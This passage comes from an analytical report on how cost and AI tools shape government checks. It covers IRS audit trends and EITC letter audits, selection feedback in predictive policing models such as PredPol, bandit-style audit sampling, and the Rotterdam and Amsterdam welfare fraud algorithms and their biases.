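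None of this appears in the cost of an audit. If a family borrowed at 25% a year to replace the $5,700, six months of interest would be about $700, more than twice what the letter cost the IRS. Even a family that proves its claim would pay that interest.

Some denials are also wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has studied Tax Court cases in which the IRS conceded that the taxpayer was entitled to the EITC. These cases can't show how common wrong denials are, because few people go to court, and those who do may have unusually strong claims or good help.

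The share of wrong denials matters far more than the price of the letter. If a letter costs $274 and moves about $10,150 from a family to the government, and each dollar taken wrongly counts as a loss, the letter breaks even when just under half of the money rightfully belonged to the family. The IRS has estimated that between 23% and 32% of EITC dollars across all claimants are paid in error. The share is presumably higher among flagged returns, but it can't be measured from the audits because more than half of them close without the family sending any evidence.

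## What happens to the mix of audits when budgets and tools change?

The evidence that cost steers audits comes mostly from simulations, but the IRS's own record also offers a test. When its budget tightens, each dollar has to recover more, so the agency should cut in-person audits before audits by mail. In-person audits should return when money is plentiful. Since 2010 the IRS has gone through a long period of tight budgets, a large funding increase and a sudden cut.

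### Before and after the 2022 funding

Boning and colleagues found that audit rates fell by 40% between tax years 2010 and 2014. The IRS data book for 2025 covers the years after that and counts audits that the agency had closed or still had open in September 2025.

| Returns | Audits, 2015 returns | Audits, 2019 returns | Audits, 2022 returns so far | Audit rate, 2015 | Audit rate, 2019 | Audit rate, 2022 so far |
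|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITC | 329,000 | 211,000 | 181,000 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Income $1 million to $5 million | 12,091 | 10,113 | 16,006 | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Income $5 million to $10 million | 1,745 | 1,368 | 3,157 | 5.2% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Income $10 million or more | 2,008 | 2,824 | 2,773 | 9.5% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Corporations | 15,700 | 7,011 | 5,170 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Partnerships | 8,399 | 3,406 | 1,611 | 0.2% | 0.1% | under 0.05% |

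(The corporations row leaves out S corporations.)

Audits of corporations and partnerships fell by more than half between the 2015 and 2019 returns. The IRS does nearly all of these audits in the field, so the drop fits the prediction. The figures for individuals fit it less well. EITC audits, the cheapest kind, fell by 36%, while audits of people with incomes of $1 million to $5 million fell by only 16%, and audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more rose. An agency that ranked cases purely by return on cost would have kept the EITC audits, which are done by mail.

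Audit rates are weaker evidence than they look because the IRS doesn't adjust its income bands for inflation. The rate for incomes of $1 million to $5 million fell from 3.0% for 2016 returns to 0.9% for 2021 returns. Audits fell by 40%, but more than half of the fall in the rate came from growth in the number of people in the band, from 450,000 to 868,000. At $10 million or more, the rate fell from 8.9% to 6.6% over the same years even though the number of audits doubled.

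In August 2022 Congress gave the IRS about $79.4 billion to spend through 2031. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), later laws took back or blocked about two-thirds of it, leaving roughly $25.9 billion. The Treasury told the IRS not to use the money to raise audit rates for small businesses or for households with incomes below $400,000.

Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that the IRS's audit and collection staff grew from 20,098 at the end of fiscal 2023 to 27,217 a year later. New audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 to 58,000, while new audits of people with incomes below that fell. A larger budget should produce this shift, but the Treasury's instruction would have moved audits in the same direction whatever they cost.

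Partnership audits did not recover. The IRS started 6,709 in fiscal 2023 and only 2,285 in fiscal 2024, when it had the most staff. New examiners take years to train, even when there is money to hire them immediately. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, attributed the decline to a reorganization, staff moves, training delays and, later, the 2025 staff cuts, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025*.

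### The 2023 changes to EITC audits

In September 2023, Commissioner Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee in a letter that the IRS would send substantially fewer audit letters about the EITC and several other credits in fiscal 2024. He said internal research had confirmed the general findings on race, and that the number of EITC audits was a major cause of the racial gap. He also argued that relying too much on audits to fix basic errors can cause eligible people to lose their credits.

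The number of EITC audits the IRS closed fell from 167,091 in fiscal 2024 to 93,857 in fiscal 2025. By September 2025 it had audited 0.3% of EITC returns for 2023, compared with 0.8% for 2022. The 2023 rate can still rise, but probably not by much, because the IRS opens many of these audits before it pays the refund.

The IRS also changed how it picks EITC cases. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that a new scoring model largely replaced the old one in the Dependent Database in 2024. The IRS also planned to test a machine-learning model against the whole database. The IRS and the Social Security Administration filled in many missing parental Social Security numbers, mostly mothers'. Fathers' numbers are still missing more often for Black and Hispanic claimants than for White ones.

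Nobody has shown what these changes did to the racial gap. In May 2025 the IRS had no results to report, and TIGTA criticized it for not setting measurable goals. The lower volume alone may have narrowed the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* cites a preliminary analysis by Hertz and colleagues in which auditing EITC claimants at the same rate as everyone else would narrow the gap about as much as auditing Black and non-Black claimants at equal rates. The IRS has moved toward the first approach, so the overall gap could have shrunk even if the new model is no fairer than the old one.

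### Fiscal 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. The IRS's audit and collection staff fell by 27% to 19,612 by the end of September, and to 17,517 by January 2026. The agency used up its 2022 enforcement money in December 2025. It expects to spend $5.1 billion on enforcement in fiscal 2026, down from $7.2 billion the year before.

TIGTA's August 2026 report on enforcement trends found that audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) attributes the decline to staffing cuts. Tax proposed in field audits fell from $23.0 billion to $19.1 billion, while tax proposed by letter rose from $6.0 billion to $7.7 billion.

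The largest companies account for most of the fall in tax proposed in field audits, so these totals support the cost explanation less strongly than they appear to. For corporations with at least $20 billion in assets, proposed tax fell by $3.2 billion, about four-fifths of the total drop. The IRS closed more audits of these companies than the year before, 281 compared with 250, so a few very large cases could explain the change. Among individuals, the tax proposed in field audits rose from $3.5 billion to $3.8 billion.

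The number of audits is better evidence. The IRS data books for 2024 and 2025 allow a comparison of the individual audits it closed.

| Individual audits closed | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All field audits | 60,391 | 47,811 | −21% |
| Field, income from $1 to under $200,000 | 29,608 | 15,736 | −47% |
| Field, income $500,000 or more | 13,990 | 17,132 | +22% |
| All letters | 383,623 | 393,767 | +3% |
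| Letters about the EITC | 166,252 | 92,817 | −44% |
| Letters about anything else | 217,371 | 300,950 | +38% |
| Letters, income $500,000 or more | 15,040 | 28,586 | +90% |

The mix shifted from visits to letters, but not because field staff left at a higher rate. CPA Practice Advisor (2025) reported in July that, according to TIGTA, the IRS had lost 26% of its revenue agents, who audit people's and businesses' books, and 27% of its tax examiners, who review and process returns.

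But the shift did not make audits more concentrated on EITC families. The IRS sent far fewer letters about the credit and more about other things, so the total hardly changed. This fits the idea that staff trained to audit by letter will keep doing so, whatever the subject. The data books don't list the subjects of the other letters. The IRS proposed the most tax, $2.9 billion, in 67,787 letters to people who reported no positive income, a group that includes business owners with losses.

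Field audits shifted toward high incomes, falling by almost half for people below $200,000 and rising for people above $500,000. Boning and colleagues estimated that in-person audits in the bottom half of the income distribution initially bring in slightly less than they cost, so an agency short of field examiners has good reason to cut those first. The Treasury's $400,000 rule is another reason to focus on higher incomes.

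The IRS also shifted toward auditing high earners by mail. It did 52% of its audits of people with incomes of $500,000 or more by mail in fiscal 2024 and 63% in fiscal 2025. This may be partly because the agency was under pressure to audit more high earners, and letters are the cheapest way to raise the count. About 39% of the closed audits of 2022 returns with incomes of $500,000 to $1 million ended without a change, compared with 10% of EITC audits, though unanswered letters lower the EITC figure.

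Closed audits reflect decisions that the IRS often made a year or more earlier, when it was still hiring. New audits show the effect of the cuts sooner, but the published figures conflict. TIGTA reports that new audits of individuals fell by 30% overall and by 27% for incomes above $400,000, which would mean that high earners' share rose slightly. The rounded counts in Taxgirl's account imply that their share fell. In those counts, new audits fell by 26% for incomes above $400,000 (from 58,000 to 43,000) and by 21% overall, with a drop from 329,000 to 264,000 for incomes at or below $400,000. Neither set of figures shows a large shift toward poorer taxpayers.

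The IRS's Small Business and Self-Employed Division also stopped opening new audits from March to September 2025. It told TIGTA this was because of "uncertainty around the availability of resources," according to The Fiscal Times. Long audits are risky to start when an agency doesn't know which examiners it will still employ next year. An unstable budget could therefore favor audits by letter even if its average size stayed the same, and the fixed-budget experiment doesn't capture this effect. Because audits can take years to close, most of the damage from the pause will show up after fiscal 2025.

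The record supports a weaker claim than the simulations do. Tight budgets seem to reduce the most labor-intensive audits, especially of businesses, but political instructions can quickly change which individuals face the remaining audits. The IRS changed its funding, staff, targets and scoring within three years, so we can't tell from these totals how much each change mattered.

### Does AI make expensive audits cheaper?

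AI could weaken the incentive to choose cheap cases if it cut the cost of field audits by a larger percentage than the cost of letters. In the earlier invented example, a letter returns $16 per dollar spent and a $1,000 field audit returns $10. Software that halved both costs would raise the returns to $32 and $20, so the letter would still return more. The returns would be equal if software cut the cost of the field audit alone by 37.5%, to $625, or if it picked better field cases and raised their average recovery from $10,000 to $16,000.

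Most of the IRS's enforcement software helps choose cases. GAO counted 126 active uses of AI at the agency in June 2025, up from 10 reported in 2022. Of the 126, 61% were still in development. Of the 43 that deal with tax compliance and fraud, 18 were in operation. The software typically gives a return a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official decides whether to go ahead. Choosing cases this way can raise the amount a field audit recovers, but an examiner still has to go through the books.

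Other tools might save examiners some of that work. The IRS uses or is developing software that transcribes, summarizes and reviews documents, and one tool analyzes past appeals to improve future audits. It is unclear whether these tools save more time on in-person audits than on audits by mail. The IRS is not in a good position to find out, because it listed no expected benefit for more than a quarter of the entries in its AI inventory, and GAO found no process for ensuring that AI spending serves the agency's goals.

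Automation already adds checks where each one costs the IRS little. For example, one AI system pauses a refund when it detects signs of identity theft, and an employee reviews the case only afterwards. Meanwhile, the taxpayer has to wait for the money.

Tax collection shows a similar pattern, although its software is older and simpler. The IRS restarted several automatic notices about unpaid tax in February 2024, and revenue from such notices rose by nearly 12% that fiscal year. From fiscal 2023 to 2025, 84% of enforcement revenue came from collecting tax the IRS already knew about. Yet about 77% of the estimated gap between tax owed and tax paid on time comes from underreporting, which the IRS usually has to discover before it can collect the tax.

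### Large partnerships

Partnerships are the clearest case of the IRS using AI to look for expensive problems. In the 2023 letter, Werfel said that the agency was examining 75 of the largest US partnerships, which new AI tools had helped it identify as high-risk. A model could help because one partnership can have layers of owners, and no examiner could search through those by hand across thousands of returns.

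The published results don't show whether it worked. Of the 3,845 closed audits of partnership returns for 2021, 89% ended without a change, compared with 40% for 2015 returns. Another 1,403 audits were still open, and audits that lead to a change tend to take longer. Even if all of those ended in a change, the no-change rate would be 65%. But these figures cover partnerships of all sizes and don't separate out the ones that AI helped to select. The no-change rate is also a poor measure for partnerships, because it is based on changes to tax owed and most partnerships owe no tax themselves.

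A high no-change rate could mean that the IRS picked honest partnerships or that its examiners could not find what was wrong. Better selection fixes only the first problem. Meanwhile, new partnership audits fell to 1,589 in fiscal 2025, less than a quarter of the 2023 figure. A model that ranks partnerships well has little effect if the IRS has very few examiners available to audit them.

### Auditing a business by letter

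The IRS is also trying to check some business returns more cheaply. In August 2024 it began a trial in which a machine-learning model picks sole proprietors who claim the EITC or similar credits, and the agency audits their business expenses by mail. TIGTA reports that the trial follows up on Elzayn and colleagues' finding that focusing on total underreporting would raise more money and reduce the racial gap. The IRS expected that choosing larger businesses would lower the share of Black taxpayers among those it might audit.

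Elzayn and colleagues estimated that auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about 16 times as much as auditing one without it. Auditing by letter could remove much of that difference, but only by checking less. If the plumber who earned $90,000 reported $20,000 by inventing $70,000 of expenses, a request for receipts could expose this. If the plumber instead left out $70,000 of cash income, the receipts might all be in order and the audit would find nothing.

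Auditing expenses by letter could also spread the problem of unanswered mail to a new group. A plumber who bought the pipes but kept poor records, or never saw the letter, could lose a legitimate deduction, and the IRS would record the result as recovered tax. A fair test of the trial would compare the letters with full audits of similar businesses rather than rely on the amount of tax proposed in the letters. Another of the IRS's AI projects aims to simplify its notices, which might help if it gets more people to reply.

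### An "AI-first" agency with fewer experts

The 2025 cuts also removed many of the people who build and oversee these systems. The IRS's research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff, and the team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its people. The technology chief's AI team lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects.

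One research official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for ranking returns because the program might no longer have the staff to do the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would leave less data for retraining models.

The agency's leaders still want more AI. In August 2025 the Treasury's chief information officer ordered its technology offices to start using approved AI tools immediately. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the head of the IRS was promoting an "AI-first IRS" to make its workforce more productive. The IRS had hired more than 4,000 people that year, but its headcount had hardly changed since the cuts.

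How new software changes the mix of audits depends on which work it takes over. Tools that draft letters, sort replies and close simple cases would let the same staff send more letters. Tools that trace money through a partnership or reconcile a business's books would help with the audits the IRS has cut most. The agency would still need trained examiners to question the owners and defend the findings in a dispute.

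## Can a system learn about people it never checks?

An agency that trains its selection model on its own audit files learns only about the people it chose to check. If it chose some of them because they were cheap to check, it can also end up with more data for targeting people like them.

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people break a rule at the same rate, 10%. A check costs $25 in the first group and $100 in the second. An agency spends $20,000 on each group, so it checks 800 people in the first and 200 in the second. It finds 80 violations in the first group and 20 in the second. A model that treats everyone without a recorded violation as honest estimates the risk at 0.8% in the first group and 0.2% in the second.

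If the agency then divides 1,000 checks in proportion to those scores, it again makes 800 and 200 checks and finds 80 and 20 violations. The false difference never grows, but nothing in the data corrects it. If the agency gives the scores more weight by dividing the checks in proportion to their squares, the split becomes 941 to 59 in the second year and 996 to 4 in the third. This is called selection feedback because the choice of whom to check shapes the data that guide the next choice.

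Dividing violations by checks would fix the comparison in this example, because the rate is 10% in both groups. But that works only if the people checked are a fair sample of their group. If better records let the agency pick likely violators in the first group, its hit rate there will be higher even though the groups behave alike. A small sample can also mislead. If the agency checks only 20 people in the second group, it has a 12% chance of finding no violations, and if it then stops checking, it will never discover the mistake.

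### Drug policing in Oakland

Researchers have studied this loop most closely in policing. In *To predict and serve?* (2016, reposted by the AI Incident Database), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested what the crime-prediction software PredPol would do with drug crime records from Oakland, California. To estimate actual drug use, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

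Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland and varied mainly with population density. But drug arrests in 2010 clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

PredPol's published algorithm is based on models of earthquakes and aftershocks. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in that area, and the areas with the highest predictions get extra police attention the next day. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

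In a second simulation, they assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the software's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted areas and elsewhere grew steadily. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows what happens if extra patrols find more crime, but not how much more they find.

Some critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that most drug use takes place indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. This makes the survey estimates a reasonable guide to where drug users are. But police can see drug use more easily on the street, so visibility might explain some of the clustering. The second simulation doesn't depend on the survey, because the feedback would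 distort even initially accurate records.

### When does the loop run away?

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as an urn of colored balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day, the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same color.

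If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers. An urn that starts with eight red balls and two black ones will settle at 80% red on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. More patrolling doesn't move that average towards the correct 50%.

Now let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances that a visit to each area uncovers a crime, and let $x$ be the share of red balls. The chances of adding a red or a black ball on a given day are

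$$x\lambda_A \quad\text{and}\quad (1-x)\lambda_B.$$

If the two rates differ at all, the feedback loop eventually sends the officer only to the area with the higher rate. For example, if visits uncover crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, the officer ends up going only to B, although patrols in proportion to crime would send about 48% of visits to A and 52% to B.

The imbalance can take a very long time to develop. From an even start with many balls of each color, the black balls have to multiply about 2,000-fold before they outnumber the red ones two to one. A system that discards old records, as PredPol does, can become lopsided much sooner because new discoveries make up more of its data. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn that gradually loses balls, using estimated drug use in two Oakland areas. The simulation converged on sending every patrol to one area, although that area's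 correct share was 57%.

Their correction is to discount discoveries from places the police visit often. After each discovery, the system draws a second ball and keeps the new record only if the second ball's color differs from the first. The chances of adding a red or a black ball become

$$x(1-x)\lambda_A \quad\text{and}\quad x(1-x)\lambda_B,$$

which are in the same ratio as the true crime rates. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system discards 90% of the discoveries there and 10% of those in B. Police could apply this filter without changing the prediction software. In simulations with PredPol itself, the uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the true ratio.

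The filter can't help with an area that officers never visit, because the area yields no discoveries to keep. The urn model gives every area with a ball in the urn some chance of a visit, but a system that patrols only the top-ranked areas does not.

### Crimes that victims report

A burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. PredPol's defense relied on this difference between crimes that victims report and crimes that officers find. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said it did not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied that the argument was about any model trained on uncorrected police records, and that victims' willingness to report crimes also varies between neighborhoods.

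Ensign and colleagues added such reports to the urn. Let $w$ be the weight on reported crimes and $1-w$ the weight on discovered ones, and suppose that both reflect the true crime rates. The share of red balls then settles where

$$x=\frac{w\lambda_A+(1-w)x\lambda_A}{w(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)+(1-w)\big(x\lambda_A+(1-x)\lambda_B\big)}.$$

With only reported crimes ($w=1$), this gives the correct share. With equal weights and the rates for the two Oakland areas, it gives about 60% instead of the correct 57%. In this case, reports therefore reduce the error from 43 percentage points to three. The objection is strong for crimes that victims usually report, but much weaker for drug possession, which has no victim to report it.

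In tax, third-party reports limit the feedback in the same way, though not for cash income.

There is less evidence from actual use. As The Markup (2021) notes, the Oakland study did not use real PredPol predictions. PredPol's founders later studied arrests in Los Angeles (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). According to The Markup, they found that people of color made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't rule out feedback, because analysts often work from the same police records as the software.

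### Audits that both earn and inform

A tax agency wants each audit to recover money, but it also wants to know how much tax is missing among people it doesn't audit. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, treated these aims as a single "bandit" problem. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Here, each tax return is a machine, and the payout is the error an audit finds. The agency may never see the same taxpayer twice, so a model has to use the results of past audits to predict the errors on similar returns.

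A "greedy" system audits the returns with the highest predicted errors. The researchers' alternative, Adaptive Bin Sampling, gives every return some chance of an audit:

1. A random forest trained on earlier audits predicts the error on each return. The agency can take a few of the highest predictions outright.
2. A formula converts the predictions into scores without changing their order. One setting controls how strongly the scores favor the returns with the largest predicted errors.
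3. The system sorts the returns into bins with similar scores.
4. It draws a bin at random, favoring bins with high average scores, and then picks a return from that bin with equal chances for all. It repeats this until it has used up its audits.
5. When the results arrive, it estimates the average error in the whole population and retrains the forest.

The estimate corrects for the uneven chances of selection. If $p_i$ is the chance that the system audits return $i$, $\delta_i$ is the misreport amount and $N$ is the number of returns, the estimated average error is

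$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}}\frac{\delta_i}{p_i},$$

leaving aside the survey weights. Each return contributes $\delta_i/p_i$ with probability $p_i$, so on average it contributes exactly $\delta_i$.

Suppose an agency audits 20 of 100 high-risk returns and finds an average error of $5,000, and audits 9 of 900 low-risk returns and finds an average error of $200. The plain average over the 29 audits is about $3,500. Counting each high-risk result five times and each low-risk result 100 times corrects for the different audit rates and gives an estimated population average of $680. The weighting makes this estimate unstable, because a single $50,000 error among the nine low-risk audits would raise it by about $5,000.

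Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on data from random research audits of 2006 to 2014 returns, treating the audited returns as the whole population. Each method selected 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and got the results a year late. For the first two years, all the methods selected returns at random.

| Method | Revenue | Bias of the population estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | No-change rate |
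|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with 10% random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Bin sampling, higher revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Bin sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The revenue differences among the last four methods are within the margin of error. Greedy selection found plenty of money but gave misleading estimates for the people it didn't check. Bin sampling removed nearly all of the bias with little or no loss of revenue, but its estimates varied widely between runs.

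The typical error, which combines bias and variation, is about 19% for greedy selection, 25% for the steadier version of bin sampling and 10% for greedy selection with some random audits. Adding random audits to greedy selection therefore gave the best estimate for a single year at this sample size. But bin sampling's errors shrink with more audits or when averaged over years, whereas a biased model can stay wrong in the same direction. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates unacceptable for many government uses if they have no guarantee against bias.

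They also tried an "optimistic" method that favors returns with uncertain predictions. It audited more high earners, whose errors are harder to predict, but raised no more money than greedy selection.

Greedy selection did not get stuck auditing the same kinds of returns in this test, perhaps because the conditions were favorable. It began with two years of random data, and its prediction errors led it to audit a varied mix of people. It also audited more than one return in twenty, while in reality fewer than one in a hundred are audited. Every simulated audit revealed whatever a nearly line-by-line examination had found, while an ordinary audit covers only a few items.

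### Should audit results train the IRS's models?

The IRS's traditional scoring formula for individual returns learns only from random research audits, which protects it from selection feedback. Its newer AI models mostly learn from current tax returns, not audits. They learn how the lines of a return usually relate to one another, predict what each line should contain, and flag large differences. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (May 2025) covers models for individual returns, mid-sized corporations and large partnerships, and recommends using audit results to monitor and refine them.

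There is a good case for using audit results in models that flag unusual returns. Without them, a model can't separate honest oddities from errors, and if many people overstate the same deduction, the overstatement looks normal. Audit results would show which unusual returns contain errors. They could also show whether the models work, which TIGTA found the IRS could not readily demonstrate. In a pilot, audits of individual returns selected by one model raised more tax per hour than those selected by existing methods but had a higher no-change rate, and the IRS had not decided whether to use the model. In Henderson and colleagues' simulations, adding results from non-random audits improved selection.

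TIGTA suggests that the IRS use the results to refine the model so that it stops recommending "consistently unproductive" issues. But unless examiners keep checking those issues on some returns, the IRS won't notice if taxpayers later start to abuse them. TIGTA's example of a productive issue is one that leads to a tax adjustment. If the IRS ignored the size of the adjustment, the model would favor small, predictable errors, as Black and colleagues' classifiers did.

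TIGTA proposes a partial safeguard, which is to learn from issues that examiners add themselves. That could reveal what the model misses on returns already under audit, but not on returns nobody audits.

Timing adds another bias, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. For 2021 returns, the IRS began its first audits in October 2022 and last ran the model that picks issues on individual returns in February 2023. Only audits that opened and closed within those few months could have informed that model, and they would have been unusually quick.

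TIGTA reported that 36 of the first 82 audits prompted by the partnership model had closed by December 2025. According to The Tax Adviser's *IRS watchdog cites resource limits, duplication in partnership audits*, 92% of those 36 ended without a change. TIGTA said the IRS may need to refine the model further. But a model trained on these results would learn to rate such partnerships as low risk, even if the examiners had missed what was wrong.

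The IRS agreed to a recommendation that it use audit results, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance on AI, but TIGTA still listed the recommendation as open in January 2026. The IRS could limit the bias by auditing a small random share of the returns and issues that its models rank low, recording each one's chance of selection, and weighting the results accordingly. Weighting can't replace these audits, because a return that had no chance of selection has no result to weight.

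### The price of random checks

Random audits examine more honest people than targeted audits do. In Henderson and colleagues' test, fully random selection raised less than a third as much as greedy selection, and more than half of its audits found nothing substantial. Research audits are also more intrusive than ordinary ones. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that fruitless audits can harm later compliance.

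An agency can reduce bias by choosing only some people at random. Making a tenth of the audits random cut greedy selection's bias from 16.4% to 6.1%. It lowered revenue by about 5%, which is within the margin of error, and added about 11 fruitless audits for every 600. These figures come from a sample that overrepresents some kinds of returns, so the lost revenue and number of fruitless audits could differ at the real IRS.

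The IRS has shrunk its research program from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 4,000 for 2021. GAO found that the IRS drew only 1,500 of those 4,000 in a way that gave every return a chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because an AI model predicted a large change in tax. The redesigned program includes fewer than 500 EITC returns a year, down from more than 2,500. That drop alone would roughly double the sampling error for that group.

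To make up for the smaller samples, the IRS is exploring whether to combine ordinary audits with research audits when it estimates unpaid tax. This could reduce random error. But if the IRS can't correct for how it chose the ordinary audits, their bias would enter the estimates that researchers use to detect bias in audit selection.

If the IRS went back to about 14,000 random audits a year, they would equal roughly 3% of the individual audits it closed in fiscal 2025, but would take a larger share of examiners' time. They would also burden the people selected. The IRS could reduce that burden by paying people for their time, or by checking a single item when it needs to learn about only one rule.

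The new tax deduction for overtime pay would suit such a check. Holtzblatt (2026), in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, told Congress that 25 million filers had claimed it by mid-April, far more than the Tax Policy Center's estimate of how many would benefit. Employers did not have to report the relevant overtime separately for 2025, and a new deduction has no audit history. Holtzblatt expects no reliable data on compliance before the deduction expires at the end of 2028. The IRS could measure compliance sooner by asking a random sample of claimants only for their pay records, provided it followed up with those who didn't reply instead of counting their claims as invalid.

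## Does the pattern hold outside taxation?

The audit pattern could be specific to the IRS, which can audit cheaply by letter and has faced a long political fight over one tax credit. Welfare offices, child protection services and agencies that monitor pollution also have more cases than their staff can check, but their records, costs and legal powers differ. Welfare and child protection agencies hold detailed files on poor families, while satellites that measure methane reveal emissions from oil and gas companies.

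### What a welfare office knows

A welfare office needs to know what claimants earn and whom they live with to calculate their benefits. Dutch law also requires claimants to report changes in their finances or living situation, and each report or appointment adds to the office's file on them. The office has no such file on a household that lives on its salary.

Rotterdam, the second-largest Dutch city, used these files to predict which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients were breaking the rules. From 2017 to 2021, it investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some only had to send documents such as bank statements, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

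The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its code, along with training data that the city released by accident, and published their findings in 2023. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the model's 315 inputs, which included age, gender, neighborhood, relationship history, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on a person's attitude and appearance.

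To isolate the effect of one trait, the journalists made two copies of the data, set the trait to one value for everyone in the first copy and to another for everyone in the second, and scored both. With everything else equal, the model flagged people with poor Dutch 2.22 times as often as people with good Dutch, and women 1.25 times as often as men. Parents were 1.7 times as common among the top tenth of scores as in the data overall. But when the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, the share of high scores was only 1.09 times the normal level, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to share. The effects of traits also added up, and the model flagged a hypothetical migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

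Rotterdam withheld the results of individual investigations, so the journalists couldn't check whether the groups with higher scores also broke the rules more often. There are still good reasons to distrust the scores. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample, because the city had chosen many of them through tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative dataset would have included about 880, yet age was the model's most important input.

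The city evaluated the model and found it 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means the share of investigations that find a violation would rise by half, it would go from 21% to about 32%, and about two in three investigations would still find none. The model predicted only whether there was a violation, so, like the tax classifiers that ignored the size of an error, it could rank a probable small lapse above a less probable large fraud.

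Rotterdam paused the system in 2021. According to a WIRED article that the Pulitzer Center republished, outside auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. The city had already changed the inputs four times, and it told the journalists that its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

### Amsterdam's attempt to remove the bias

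Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, selected which new welfare applications investigators should examine. It used only 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant.

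The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The original model did not use nationality as an input, but it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with Western nationality.

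Whether such a model counts as biased, and against whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
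| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No adjustment could have equalized everything. Let $p$ be the share of a group's applications that need investigation, $t$ the share of those that the model flags, and $f$ the share of its flags that are wrong. The share of sound applications that it wrongly flags is then

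$$t\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for two groups but $p$ is higher in one, the model must wrongly flag a larger share of the sound applications in that group. The figures above imply that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for others. But $p$ comes from investigators' judgments, which the city admitted were partly subjective, so some of that difference may be bias.

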